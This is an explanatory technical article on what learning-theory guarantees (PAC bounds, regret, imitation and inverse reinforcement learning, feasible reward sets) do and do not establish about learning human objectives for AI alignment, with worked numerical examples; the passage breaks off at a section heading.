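# What learning theory guarantees about acquiring human objectives, and what it leaves out

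## What a learning guarantee promises and assumes

Reward learning is a family of methods for estimating, from data about people, what they want an AI system to do. These methods are useful when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, as with helpful answers or considerate driving. The system records what people do, or asks them which of two results they prefer, and fits a scoring rule to the data. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, provides theorems about such estimates. These theorems typically guarantee that after a stated number of observations, the estimate (or the behaviour built on it) is very probably close to right.

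Such theorems are relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. How much they help depends on what "close" and "right" mean in each one, and the technical meanings are narrower than the everyday ones.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice that came out of operations research in the 1950s. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with a set of states, which are the situations the system can be in (the position of a car, the health of a patient), and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number between 0 and 1 to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for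 less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the system does in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

V(π; r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In reinforcement learning, a learner searches for a high-value policy and has to discover how the environment works from data. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the reward function. They add that one can often relax this assumption, and it is harmless for their purposes, but in alignment, learning the reward is the hard part. The theory of reward learning assumes that there is a true reward r*, which scores outcomes as the person wants them scored but which nobody observes directly. An algorithm uses human data to produce a learned reward r̂, and the learner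 then searches for a policy with high value under r̂.

Chen and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by at most η at every state and action, the value of any given policy differs by at most η/(1−γ). So if r̂ is that close to the true reward, the best policy under r̂ loses at most 2η/(1−γ) of true value. The bound doubles because r̂ may overstate the value of that policy and understate the value of the truly best one. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale that runs to 100.

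That figure is reassuring, but it assumes the error is small at every state and action. Learning from data usually achieves only a small average error over the situations in the data. Whether that is enough depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations a given policy reaches.

### Three routes to a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are records of a person's behaviour, and infers a reward function that would explain them. This requires a behavioural model, an assumed rule linking the person's reward to their actions. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best available action, which is convenient but plainly false.

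Comparisons are another source. The person sees two outcomes, A and B, and picks one. The usual assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model, which Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, write in the standard form:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r*(A) − r*(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When two options have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. The better option is chosen about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

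In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning language models, the learned reward becomes a training signal. People (or another AI system) compare pairs of responses from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The developers fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons and then search for the policy that maximises

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

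Here x is a prompt and y a response. The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The data may be the same comparisons as before, but training adds an optimisation step that favours responses r̂ scores highly, including responses unlike any that a person compared.

### PAC guarantees and regret

Leslie Valiant proposed the "probably approximately correct" framework, PAC for short, in 1984. Applied to policies, a PAC guarantee is a statement that once the number of samples n passes some threshold n(ε, δ), the learned policy π̂ satisfies

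P( V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π* is the best policy. The tolerance ε is the "approximately" and the failure probability δ is the "probably". It is easy to misread δ. It concerns the luck of the draw in collecting data: with δ = 0.05, at most one data collection in twenty would leave the learner with a policy worse than ε allows. It is not the chance that the finished system misbehaves on a given day.

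Regret measures the true reward lost by comparison with the best policy. For a learner that acts while it learns, using policies π₁, …, π_K over K episodes, the total is

Regret(K) = Σ [ V(π*; r*) − V(π_k; r*) ], summed over k = 1, …, K

A learner that never improves has regret that grows in proportion to K. If regret grows more slowly, for example in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

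A regret bound yields a PAC bound by averaging, a conversion that appears in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) and that Chen and colleagues prove in full. Run the learner for K episodes, then pick one of its K policies uniformly at random. The expected loss of that pick is the expected regret divided by K. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ) then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

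V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*) ≤ E[Regret(K)] / (δK)

If expected regret is at most C√K, the right-hand side is C/(δ√K), and K = C²/(ε²δ²) episodes suffice.

With this approach, average regret has to fall below εδ, not just ε, as *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses, so cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of episodes by a hundred. The method in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) needs fewer episodes. It repeats the whole run about 3 ln(1/δ) times and keeps the policy that tests best. If each run succeeds with probability 2/3, the chance that five runs all fail is less than 1 in 200. But finding the best policy this way requires measuring each policy's true reward, which nobody can do in reward learning. If a developer ranks the policies by r̂ instead, the guarantee applies to r̂ rather than to the true reward.

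Regret also doesn't show how losses are distributed across episodes. A total of 100 over 10,000 episodes could be a loss of 0.01 in every episode, or a loss of 1 in each of 100 episodes and none in the rest. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of drug treatment, where frequent minor side effects and infrequent severe complications can add up to the same regret. The averaging argument gives one good policy at the end, but they prove that a regret bound cannot be turned into a finite limit on the number of episodes in which the loss exceeds ε. Part of the literature uses "PAC" to mean that limit, so readers need to check which meaning a paper intends.

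### Finite classes, realizable and agnostic

The simplest general theorem concerns a learner choosing from a finite list. Let F be a set of |F| candidate functions, each with a true average loss L(f) on fresh data, where losses lie between 0 and 1. The learner sees T independent examples and picks the candidate f̂ with the lowest average loss on them. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

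L(f̂) − min L(f) ≤ √( 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / T ), the minimum running over all f in F

The bound follows because, for every candidate at once, the measured loss is within √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2T) ) of the true loss. An error of up to this size can make the chosen candidate look better than it is and the best candidate look worse. Since the chosen candidate measured at least as well as the best one, its true loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice that error.

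For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,478 examples for a thousand candidates and 14,004 for a million. This number depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, and it does not depend on the number of possible inputs, which is why a learner can generalise to prompts it has never seen.

The bound compares f̂ with the best member of F, and that member may be poor. Theorists call such a guarantee agnostic because it assumes nothing about whether the truth lies in the class. A realizable guarantee assumes that it does. In reward learning, realizability means that r* is one of the reward functions the learner searches.

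Suppose the candidate reward functions look only at the length and tone of an answer, and the best of them disagrees with people's choices on 30% of pairs. A learned function can then disagree on 35% of pairs and still satisfy an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.05. More data cannot bring the disagreement below 30%. A richer class of reward functions would lower that minimum but require more examples.

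Foster and Rakhlin show that, for square loss under realizability, the excess loss of f equals its average squared distance from the true function, so a small excess loss means that f is close to the truth. Realizability can also improve the rate. Ignoring constants, a thousand candidates and 10,000 examples give an error of about 0.026 at the general rate √(ln|F|/T) and about 0.0007 at the fast rate ln|F|/T. The faster rate is the less important benefit, since for square loss a different algorithm achieves it without realizability. But the agnostic guarantee, which doesn't assume realizability, cannot ensure that the learner has found r*.

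### What 738 answers establish

A small example shows both the strength of these results and where they stop. A developer wants to know how often people prefer answer A to answer B. Let p be the share of the population who would pick A when asked, and p̂ the share among n people sampled independently from it. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, bounds the chance of a bad estimate:

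P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 answers are enough, regardless of the population's size or the value of p. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 1,060 answers. Halving the error to 0.025 at 95% confidence takes 2,952.

The inequality assumes only that the answers are independent, so 738 answers from one person would not qualify. It requires no theory of why people answer as they do, but this also limits it, because p describes only their answers. Suppose A would serve 60% of people better, but a quarter of those people pick B because it sounds more confident, and everyone else picks B as well. Then p is 0.45. With 738 answers, the estimate very probably lands between 0.40 and 0.50, and with 73,800, between 0.445 and 0.455. The extra data makes the developer nearly certain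 that people prefer B, even though A would serve 60% of them better.

A PAC guarantee links performance on sampled examples to expected performance under the same loss function and the same distribution of examples. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization*, a system can have low expected loss and still fail to achieve what people wanted, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They propose Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces the single loss with a population of requirements, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. Better imitation of ordinary driving, for example, then cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

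Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to test a finished system against such a population. The tester draws 120 requirements at random, checks each on 35 fresh examples, and accepts the system only if it passes all of them. A system that violates more than 5% of the requirements by a margin above 0.1 is then accepted with probability at most 5%. This test takes few examples and improves on a single score. But someone still has to write the requirements, and the guarantee doesn't cover a demand that nobody thought of. They leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent the intention, though they think people find it much easier to state many specific demands than one all-embracing objective, which seems right.

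### The five parts of a theorem

Every theorem about learning human objectives has five parts, and most disputes over what a result means for alignment are about one of them.

1. The target is the quantity that the theorem concerns. It may be r* itself, the ranking that r* gives to outcomes, or the value of a policy. In the poll it is the share of people who would answer "A".
2. The data source covers who produces the data and how: experts or crowdworkers, independent samples or one long interaction, a fixed record or questions that the learner chooses.
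3. The assumed link from reward to data is a behavioural model, the Bradley–Terry model or something similar. The poll has no such link, so it supports no conclusion about what people want.
4. The error measure fixes what "close" means. An average can hide a disaster: in an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, one driving model beats another on average imitation loss because it predicts positions on wide, empty roads more accurately, while handling rare hazards far worse.
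5. The situations of use are those in which the result still has to hold. A detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields may fail on a cow standing on sand, even though its loss function was the right one.

The main theorem of Hanneke and colleagues can be read this way. They study a system that draws k responses from a reference policy and has to pick an acceptable one. The target is a response that r* accepts, where r* is a reward function that gives every response either 1 or 0 and belongs to a known class (so the setting is realizable). The data consist of m prompts, each with k responses from the reference policy and labels marking the acceptable ones. Each label equals r* without error, which is the strongest possible link between data and target. The error is the probability of picking an unacceptable response, and the theorem bounds it by ε with confidence 1 − δ over the training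 data. The theorem assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as in training, and candidate responses from the same reference policy.

The theorem also assumes that the reference policy produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ (a different γ from the discount factor). Then k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε) candidates include at least one acceptable response with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, 15 candidates are enough if γ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05. Whether a finite m suffices depends on the reward class. Hanneke and colleagues define an "alignment dimension", which is roughly the largest number of response pairs such that, for every way of choosing a winner from each pair, some reward function in the class makes the winners acceptable and the losers unacceptable. They prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite, so it replaces |F| for infinite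 classes.

The property is called "alignment learnability", and how well the name fits depends on the labels. In mathematics, a sound proof checker tests for what the user wants, a valid proof, so it is fair to assume that the labels equal r*. When crowdworkers judge whether medical advice was helpful, the claim that the system learns what the user wants depends almost entirely on that assumption.

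### The case for a theory of reward learning

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (Skalse, 2025) gives the fullest argument for seeking theoretical guarantees rather than just training a system and testing it. Skalse does not think purely empirical methods can give adequate assurance for very powerful systems, and wants safety methods that produce explicit, quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can audit. Learning theory already produces guarantees of this kind.

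The argument also depends on rewards mattering, but language models learn a great deal by imitation. Skalse replies that imitation keeps a system close to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on the games of strong human players may become slightly better than any of them, but inventing strategies that outclass all of them takes something like reward maximisation. If developers will at some point have a capable system optimise a reward function in an open-ended domain, they need to know whether the method that produced the function is reliable.

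This raises the agenda's questions. Does a given method converge to a good reward function if it runs forever, and how much data does it need to get close? How much can two reward functions differ before maximising one does harm by the standard of the other? What is the safest way to optimise r̂, given a bound on its error? Even measuring the difference between reward functions is difficult, because two of them can rank all policies identically and still be numerically far apart. Two reward functions can also be numerically very close but rank policies in exactly opposite order, if both take only tiny values.

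Skalse says a crucial question is what happens when the assumed link from reward to data is wrong. No data contain r* itself, so every method relies on assumptions about human psychology and ethics, which nobody should expect to get exactly right. Inverse reinforcement learning gets special attention because it learns from ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than labelled comparisons. A method that worked with a roughly correct model of that behaviour would therefore be very valuable.

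The case is strongest as an argument for making assumptions explicit. It is weaker as a promise of assurance, because an explicit assumption can still be very hard to check. A survey firm can audit whether 738 answers were independent, but checking whether people's choices follow from a stable r* by a known formula is a research programme in itself. In February 2025, Skalse thought a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" was realistic within one to three years if the field received somewhat more attention.

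Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right objective. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. Skalse says that the agenda does not help with inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

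## Guarantees for imitating a demonstrator

A system can match a person's performance without finding out what the person was trying to achieve. The theorems about imitation therefore compare the system with the demonstrator (called the "expert" in the literature) rather than with the best possible policy. Many still measure performance by r*, the reward that nobody observes.

### Matching feature counts

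Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as their motivating example. A competent driver can list the considerations they trade off, such as speed, following distance, lane and the risk of a collision, but cannot say how much weight each one gets. So Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is r*(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w* is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

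The value of a policy then depends only on its feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ], and V(π; r*) = w*·μ(π)

Suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's counts μ_E. Then

|V(π̃; r*) − V(π_E; r*)| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the length of w* cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The argument works for every allowed w*, so the learner does not need to find the right one.

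The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Average the discounted features over m recorded runs of the expert, which gives an estimate of μ_E.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

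When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within ε of the estimate. The system draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it until the run ends. Step 4 requires a model of the environment, so the method assumes the transition probabilities are known.

The number of runs needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the k counts:

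m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε(1−γ) is the permitted loss as a fraction of 1/(1−γ), the largest value a policy can have. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19,191 runs for a permitted loss of 10% and 76,764 for 5%.

Abbeel and Ng used far less data in a driving simulator with 15 features, where two minutes of one person's driving were enough to reproduce the style. They could judge this only by watching the result and comparing feature counts, because the experiment had no true reward to score it with. One of the five styles was to hit as many cars as possible, and the system learned that too, with a collision feature that averaged 0.133, against 0.117 for the demonstrator. This fits the theorem's guarantee, since a preference for collisions is also linear in the features.

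The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of features. If a driver slows down near schools but no feature marks a school, a policy can match every feature count and still pass the school at full speed. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features fail to express in any state, but near a school that amount could be nearly all of the reward that matters. Policies with the same average feature counts can also behave differently. If speed is the only feature, a mixture of policies that drives at 40 on half its runs and 80 on the rest matches an expert who always drives at 60.

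### Imitation as a game

With feature matching, the system cannot do much worse than the expert or much better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by also using knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad. They flip the signs of the bad features, which lets them assume that all weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

They then set up a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make ψ look worst beside the expert:

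v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the opponent can move first without changing v*, and once the weights are fixed, the best policy for them is at least as good as the expert. If some mixture has higher counts than the expert on every feature, v* is positive and the apprentice can beat the expert whatever the true weights are. With enough data and computation, the guarantee is

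V(ψ; r*) ≥ V(π_E; r*) + v* − ε

The algorithm solves the game by repeatedly shifting weight towards the features on which the latest policy trails the expert and computing the best policy for the new weights. The final mixture chooses each computed policy with equal probability. The number of expert runs required now grows with ln k instead of k ln k, because weights that sum to 1 average the errors in the feature counts, and an average cannot exceed the largest error. For 64 features, a 10% loss and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives 100,452 runs and the new one gives 14,126. Syed and Schapire think the sharper analysis would also work for the older algorithm.

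In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a bad demonstrator drove slowly, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road excursions per second. Feature matching reproduced both figures. The game algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or excursions, but it did the same without any demonstrations, so it had learned nothing useful from the bad driver. The improvement came from the designers, who had specified that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. When designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

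### Behavioural cloning and the horizon

Behavioural cloning fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It uses neither a reward function nor a model of the environment.

The classic objection is that errors compound. Suppose a run lasts H steps, each worth up to 1 point, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction e of the states that the expert visits. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most eH. After a mistake, the clone may reach states that the expert never visited, where it has no data, and earn nothing for the rest of the run. The total loss can therefore approach eH². With e = 0.001, eH² is 10 of the 100 possible points over 100 steps, and all 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this scaling can be unavoidable for a given error rate, even in an environment with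 only three states.

One remedy, used by the 2011 DAgger algorithm, is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of steps, H, if the expert can recover from a wrong action with little added loss. But the expert has to be available during training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can often do as well. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. Let Π be the class of candidate policies, n the number of recorded runs, and R the largest total reward in a run. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

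V(π_E; r*) − V(π̂; r*) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

H does not appear on the right-hand side because the proof analyzes whole runs instead of single steps. The clone loses at most R times the probability that it departs from the expert at any point in a run. The clone and the expert follow the same path until the first departure, so data from the expert's path are enough to bound that probability. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 2,801 runs are enough to limit the loss to 5% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

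This works only if ln|Π| doesn't grow with H, which typically means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns when every step carries reward. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the H/n rate across all policy classes in that setting, even if it can question the expert. In their experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies' loss, as a share of total reward, did not grow with the horizon.

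Human demonstrators are a harder case because the same driver in the same position sometimes overtakes and sometimes doesn't. For an expert who acts partly at random, the main term in the bound becomes √(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. Halving the loss then takes four times the data. Foster and colleagues prove that this dependence on σ² is unavoidable in general. They also assume realizability, which means that Π contains the person's actual way of acting. This assumption fails if, say, the driver reacts to a siren that the system doesn't record.

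### Faster rates for inverse reinforcement learning

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for two measures of error, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n and grew quadratically with the horizon, even though a learner with a model of the environment has more information than one that only clones behavior and might be expected to need fewer demonstrations.

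Their method models people as tending towards good actions without always taking the best one. It scores a policy by its reward plus β times its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The best policy under this score takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q(s, a) is the score it can expect after taking action a in state s. Rewards are linear in known features, with d weights θ. The learner solves

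min over θ of max over π of [ θ·(μ(π) − μ̂_E) + β · Entropy(π) ]

The inner maximum finds the best policy for a given θ. The outer minimum chooses the θ under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of that best policy. The derivative of the inner maximum with respect to θ is the difference between the policy's feature counts and the expert's. So unless θ reaches the edge of its permitted range, the solution matches the expert's recorded counts, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the entropy term selects among the matching policies.

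Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with unlimited data, the min-max problem has the same solution as maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward whose policy makes the expert's actions most probable. With finite data, the two problems still coincide if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise they can differ, because the recorded rewards also reflect chance in how the environment responded, which averages out only in the long run. The min-max problem remains convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The likelihood problem is generally not convex in this case, though it may use the data more efficiently. It is unknown whether any algorithm in this setting is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

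The main theorem concerns the distribution P_E of the expert's runs and the distribution P̂ of the learned policy's runs. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants,

KL(P_E ‖ P̂) ≲ KL(P_E ‖ P⋆) + (1/β) · d⋆ ln(1/δ)/n + a term of order 1/n²

P⋆ comes from the best-fitting reward in the class, so the first term on the right is zero if the expert fits the model. Otherwise, the theorem still holds, but only relative to that best fit. The effective dimension d⋆ equals βd when the expert fits and the environment is deterministic. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, in a norm where a change in the weights counts more if it alters behaviour more.

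The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. Sampling noise of order 1/√n in the feature counts shifts the estimated weights by a similar amount. Because a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, this raises the loss only by about the square of the shift, or order 1/n. The argument requires that any change in the weights alters the behaviour and that the curvature doesn't change abruptly near the minimum, but the expert need not have visited every state.

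When the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the model, a lower bound shows that no learner can improve the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. Even if a learner already knows the weights to within a tiny neighbourhood, its squared error is at least cβd/n with probability at least one half. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, which is too small for the bound to help in deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

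By standard large-sample theory, the expected KL divergence for a well-fitting expert in a deterministic environment is about d/(2n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of runs. With 10 weights and 1,000 runs, that is 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.005 means that the probability of any event, such as a collision, differs between system and expert by at most 5 percentage points. With 4,000 runs, the limit is 2.5 points. So while the KL divergence falls as 1/n, the bound on the difference in probability falls only as 1/√n.

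The same is true of lost reward. For any true reward in the linear class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the shortfall against the expert by a term of order 1/√n plus a term for the entropy bonus, which vanishes if β shrinks at the same rate. This rate is no faster than Abbeel and Ng's. The practical advantage over cloning is in problems where the distribution of whole runs is too hard to learn. In these problems, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, while a learner that knows the environment avoids this as long as the true reward is in its class.

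Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a fast rate without assuming the environment is known. Their learner runs for K episodes while an adversary searches for rewards that distinguish the learner's behaviour from N expert runs, and the method penalises both the reward and the policy. The gap between learner and expert falls as 1/K + 1/N, even when the expert acts partly at random. This gap is measured in the penalised objective rather than in true reward, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the result doesn't contradict the slower lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

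An analysis from December 2025 aims at the reward itself. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, take one long record of behaviour instead of many independent runs. They fit a policy to it by penalised maximum likelihood, then work back to a reward. With λ as the weight on entropy, every reward compatible with the expert's policy has the form

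r_f(s, a) = f(s) + λ ln π_E(a | s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s, a ]

where s′ is the next state and f can be almost any function of the state. A least-squares rule selects one member of this family, and Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in estimating it from a finite record. The bound is useful because it follows the error from the fitted policy through to the reward. However, its target is the member that the rule selects, which need not be the person's own reward. Setting f to zero, for example, leaves λ ln π_E(a | s), a reward for doing whatever the expert usually does.

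### The demonstrator's competence and environment

All the bounds on lost reward are relative to V(π_E; r*). If an expert achieves 70 points out of a possible 100 by their own standard, an imitator with ε = 5 is guaranteed 65. More demonstrations can raise that guarantee toward 70 but not above it. Only the game formulation guarantees more than the expert's score, and only if v* is positive.

Not knowing the true reward does little harm while the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all rewards compatible with the expert's policy agree on the difference in value between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor don't change. These rewards differ only by terms in a function f of the state. The terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only f at the starting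 state, which is the same for every policy. The result relies on the expert's choices being random in exactly the way the model assumes.

The cancellation fails once the environment changes. Suppose a driver brakes late on dry roads. A reward for braking late and a reward for arriving quickly and unhurt may explain this behaviour equally well, but they favour different actions on ice.

Cloning has the same difficulty, even though it involves no reward. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that if the expert's states in the new environment never occurred in the old one, even infinite data cannot determine what the expert would do in those states. They propose a policy that can stop. The learner keeps every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions, runs one of them, and uses a few others as validators. It stops at the first state where a validator would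 act differently. To choose the validators, it needs records of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that this system rarely stops in the old environment and, before stopping, does nearly as well as the expert in the new one. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a 5% tolerance on both counts, their formula gives about 8.4 million runs from each environment, compared with 2,801 for cloning when the environment stays the same. The guarantee covers only what happens before the system stops, so a car that halts in the middle lane during a blizzard satisfies it just as well as one that pulls over.

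## Guarantees for recovering the reward behind the behaviour

A system that had learned what a driver wants could work out how to drive on a road where it had seen no demonstrations. This is the main reason to recover the reward instead of just matching behaviour. But behaviour does not determine the reward, even with unlimited data from a demonstrator who never makes a mistake.

### One behaviour, many rewards

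Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this ambiguity when they formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It arises even in a world with two places, home and a café, where a person at each step either stays put or walks to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. The person always walks to the café and then stays there. Each of the four reward functions below makes that behaviour optimal.

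| Action | Likes the café | Cares about nothing | Likes arriving | Dislikes the walk there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0 | 9 | −18 |
| Stay in the café | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Walk home | 0 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

The second column is the zero reward. It explains every behaviour, because someone who cares about nothing cannot choose badly.

The last two columns come from the first by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state and set

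r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the table, Φ is 0 at home and either 10 or −20 in the café. As with the function f in the previous section, the added terms cancel over a run except at the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Starting from home, the person's behaviour is worth 9 under all three of these columns.

If the person always acts optimally, the reward for any action they never take could also be far lower than is needed to explain their behaviour. For example, they would still walk to the café if staying at home had a reward of −1,000.

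### Estimating the whole set

One response is to stop looking for a single reward. The feasible reward set contains all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much data it takes to estimate this set. In their setting a run lasts H steps, there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. A reward within those limits is feasible exactly when it has the form

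r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[ V_{h+1}(s′) | s, a ] − c_h(s, a)

Here V can be any function of state and step that is zero after the last step. The penalty c is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. The V terms are potential shaping again, and c allows unused actions to be worse.

To score an estimate of a set, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. Let R be the true feasible set and R̂ the estimate, and let ‖r − r̂‖ be the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step. The distance is the larger of these two numbers:

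max over r in R of min over r̂ in R̂ of ‖r − r̂‖

max over r̂ in R̂ of min over r in R of ‖r − r̂‖

The first number is large if the estimate misses a feasible reward, and the second is large if the estimate includes a reward far from every feasible one. Both are necessary. An estimate containing only the zero reward would score perfectly on the second number but badly on the first.

The learner can query the environment freely: it names a state, an action and a step, and sees one randomly drawn next state. Metelli and colleagues take the expert's policy as known in their main results and extend them to an unknown policy separately. They prove that any algorithm whose Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of order

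(H³SA / ε²) · ( log(1/δ) + S )

A simple algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors. It queries every combination of state, action and step equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough.

The number of states, S, appears twice, first because the learner has to visit every state, and again in the brackets because the estimate has to be right for every feasible reward at once. For a single reward with known values V, the learner needs only the expected value of the next state for each action. To cover all possible V, it needs the whole distribution over next states. In the hard case that Metelli and colleagues construct, each action the expert avoids makes half of the next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner has to find out which next states are more likely.

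For H = 10, S = 100, A = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, H³SA/ε² is 50 million and the bracket is about 103, which gives about 5 billion queries before constants. With constants included, the formula for the algorithm gives about 430 billion queries and the formula for the lower bound gives about 1 million. (The lower-bound theorem requires H of at least 12 and δ of at most 1/32, so this example is just outside it.) The number of queries grows the same way in both bounds, but in this small problem they differ by a factor of about 400,000.

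If the expert is optimal, the guarantee means that the estimated set contains a reward within ε of r*. Metelli and colleagues show that a policy optimal for that reward loses at most an amount proportional to Hε. But the estimated set also contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, and the theorem does not identify which member is close to r*. Metelli and colleagues list how to choose a single reward as an open question.

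Extra assumptions about the reward can make it harder to recover. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert picks an action that leads to state X slightly more than half the time and to state Y otherwise. The alternative action leads to each exactly half the time. The expert's choice implies that X is at least as good as Y. If sampling error puts the estimated probability of reaching X slightly below one half, the learner concludes that Y is at least as good as X. With rewards between −1 and 1, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of compatible rewards is at least 1, however small the sampling error.

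### From a feasible set to a score

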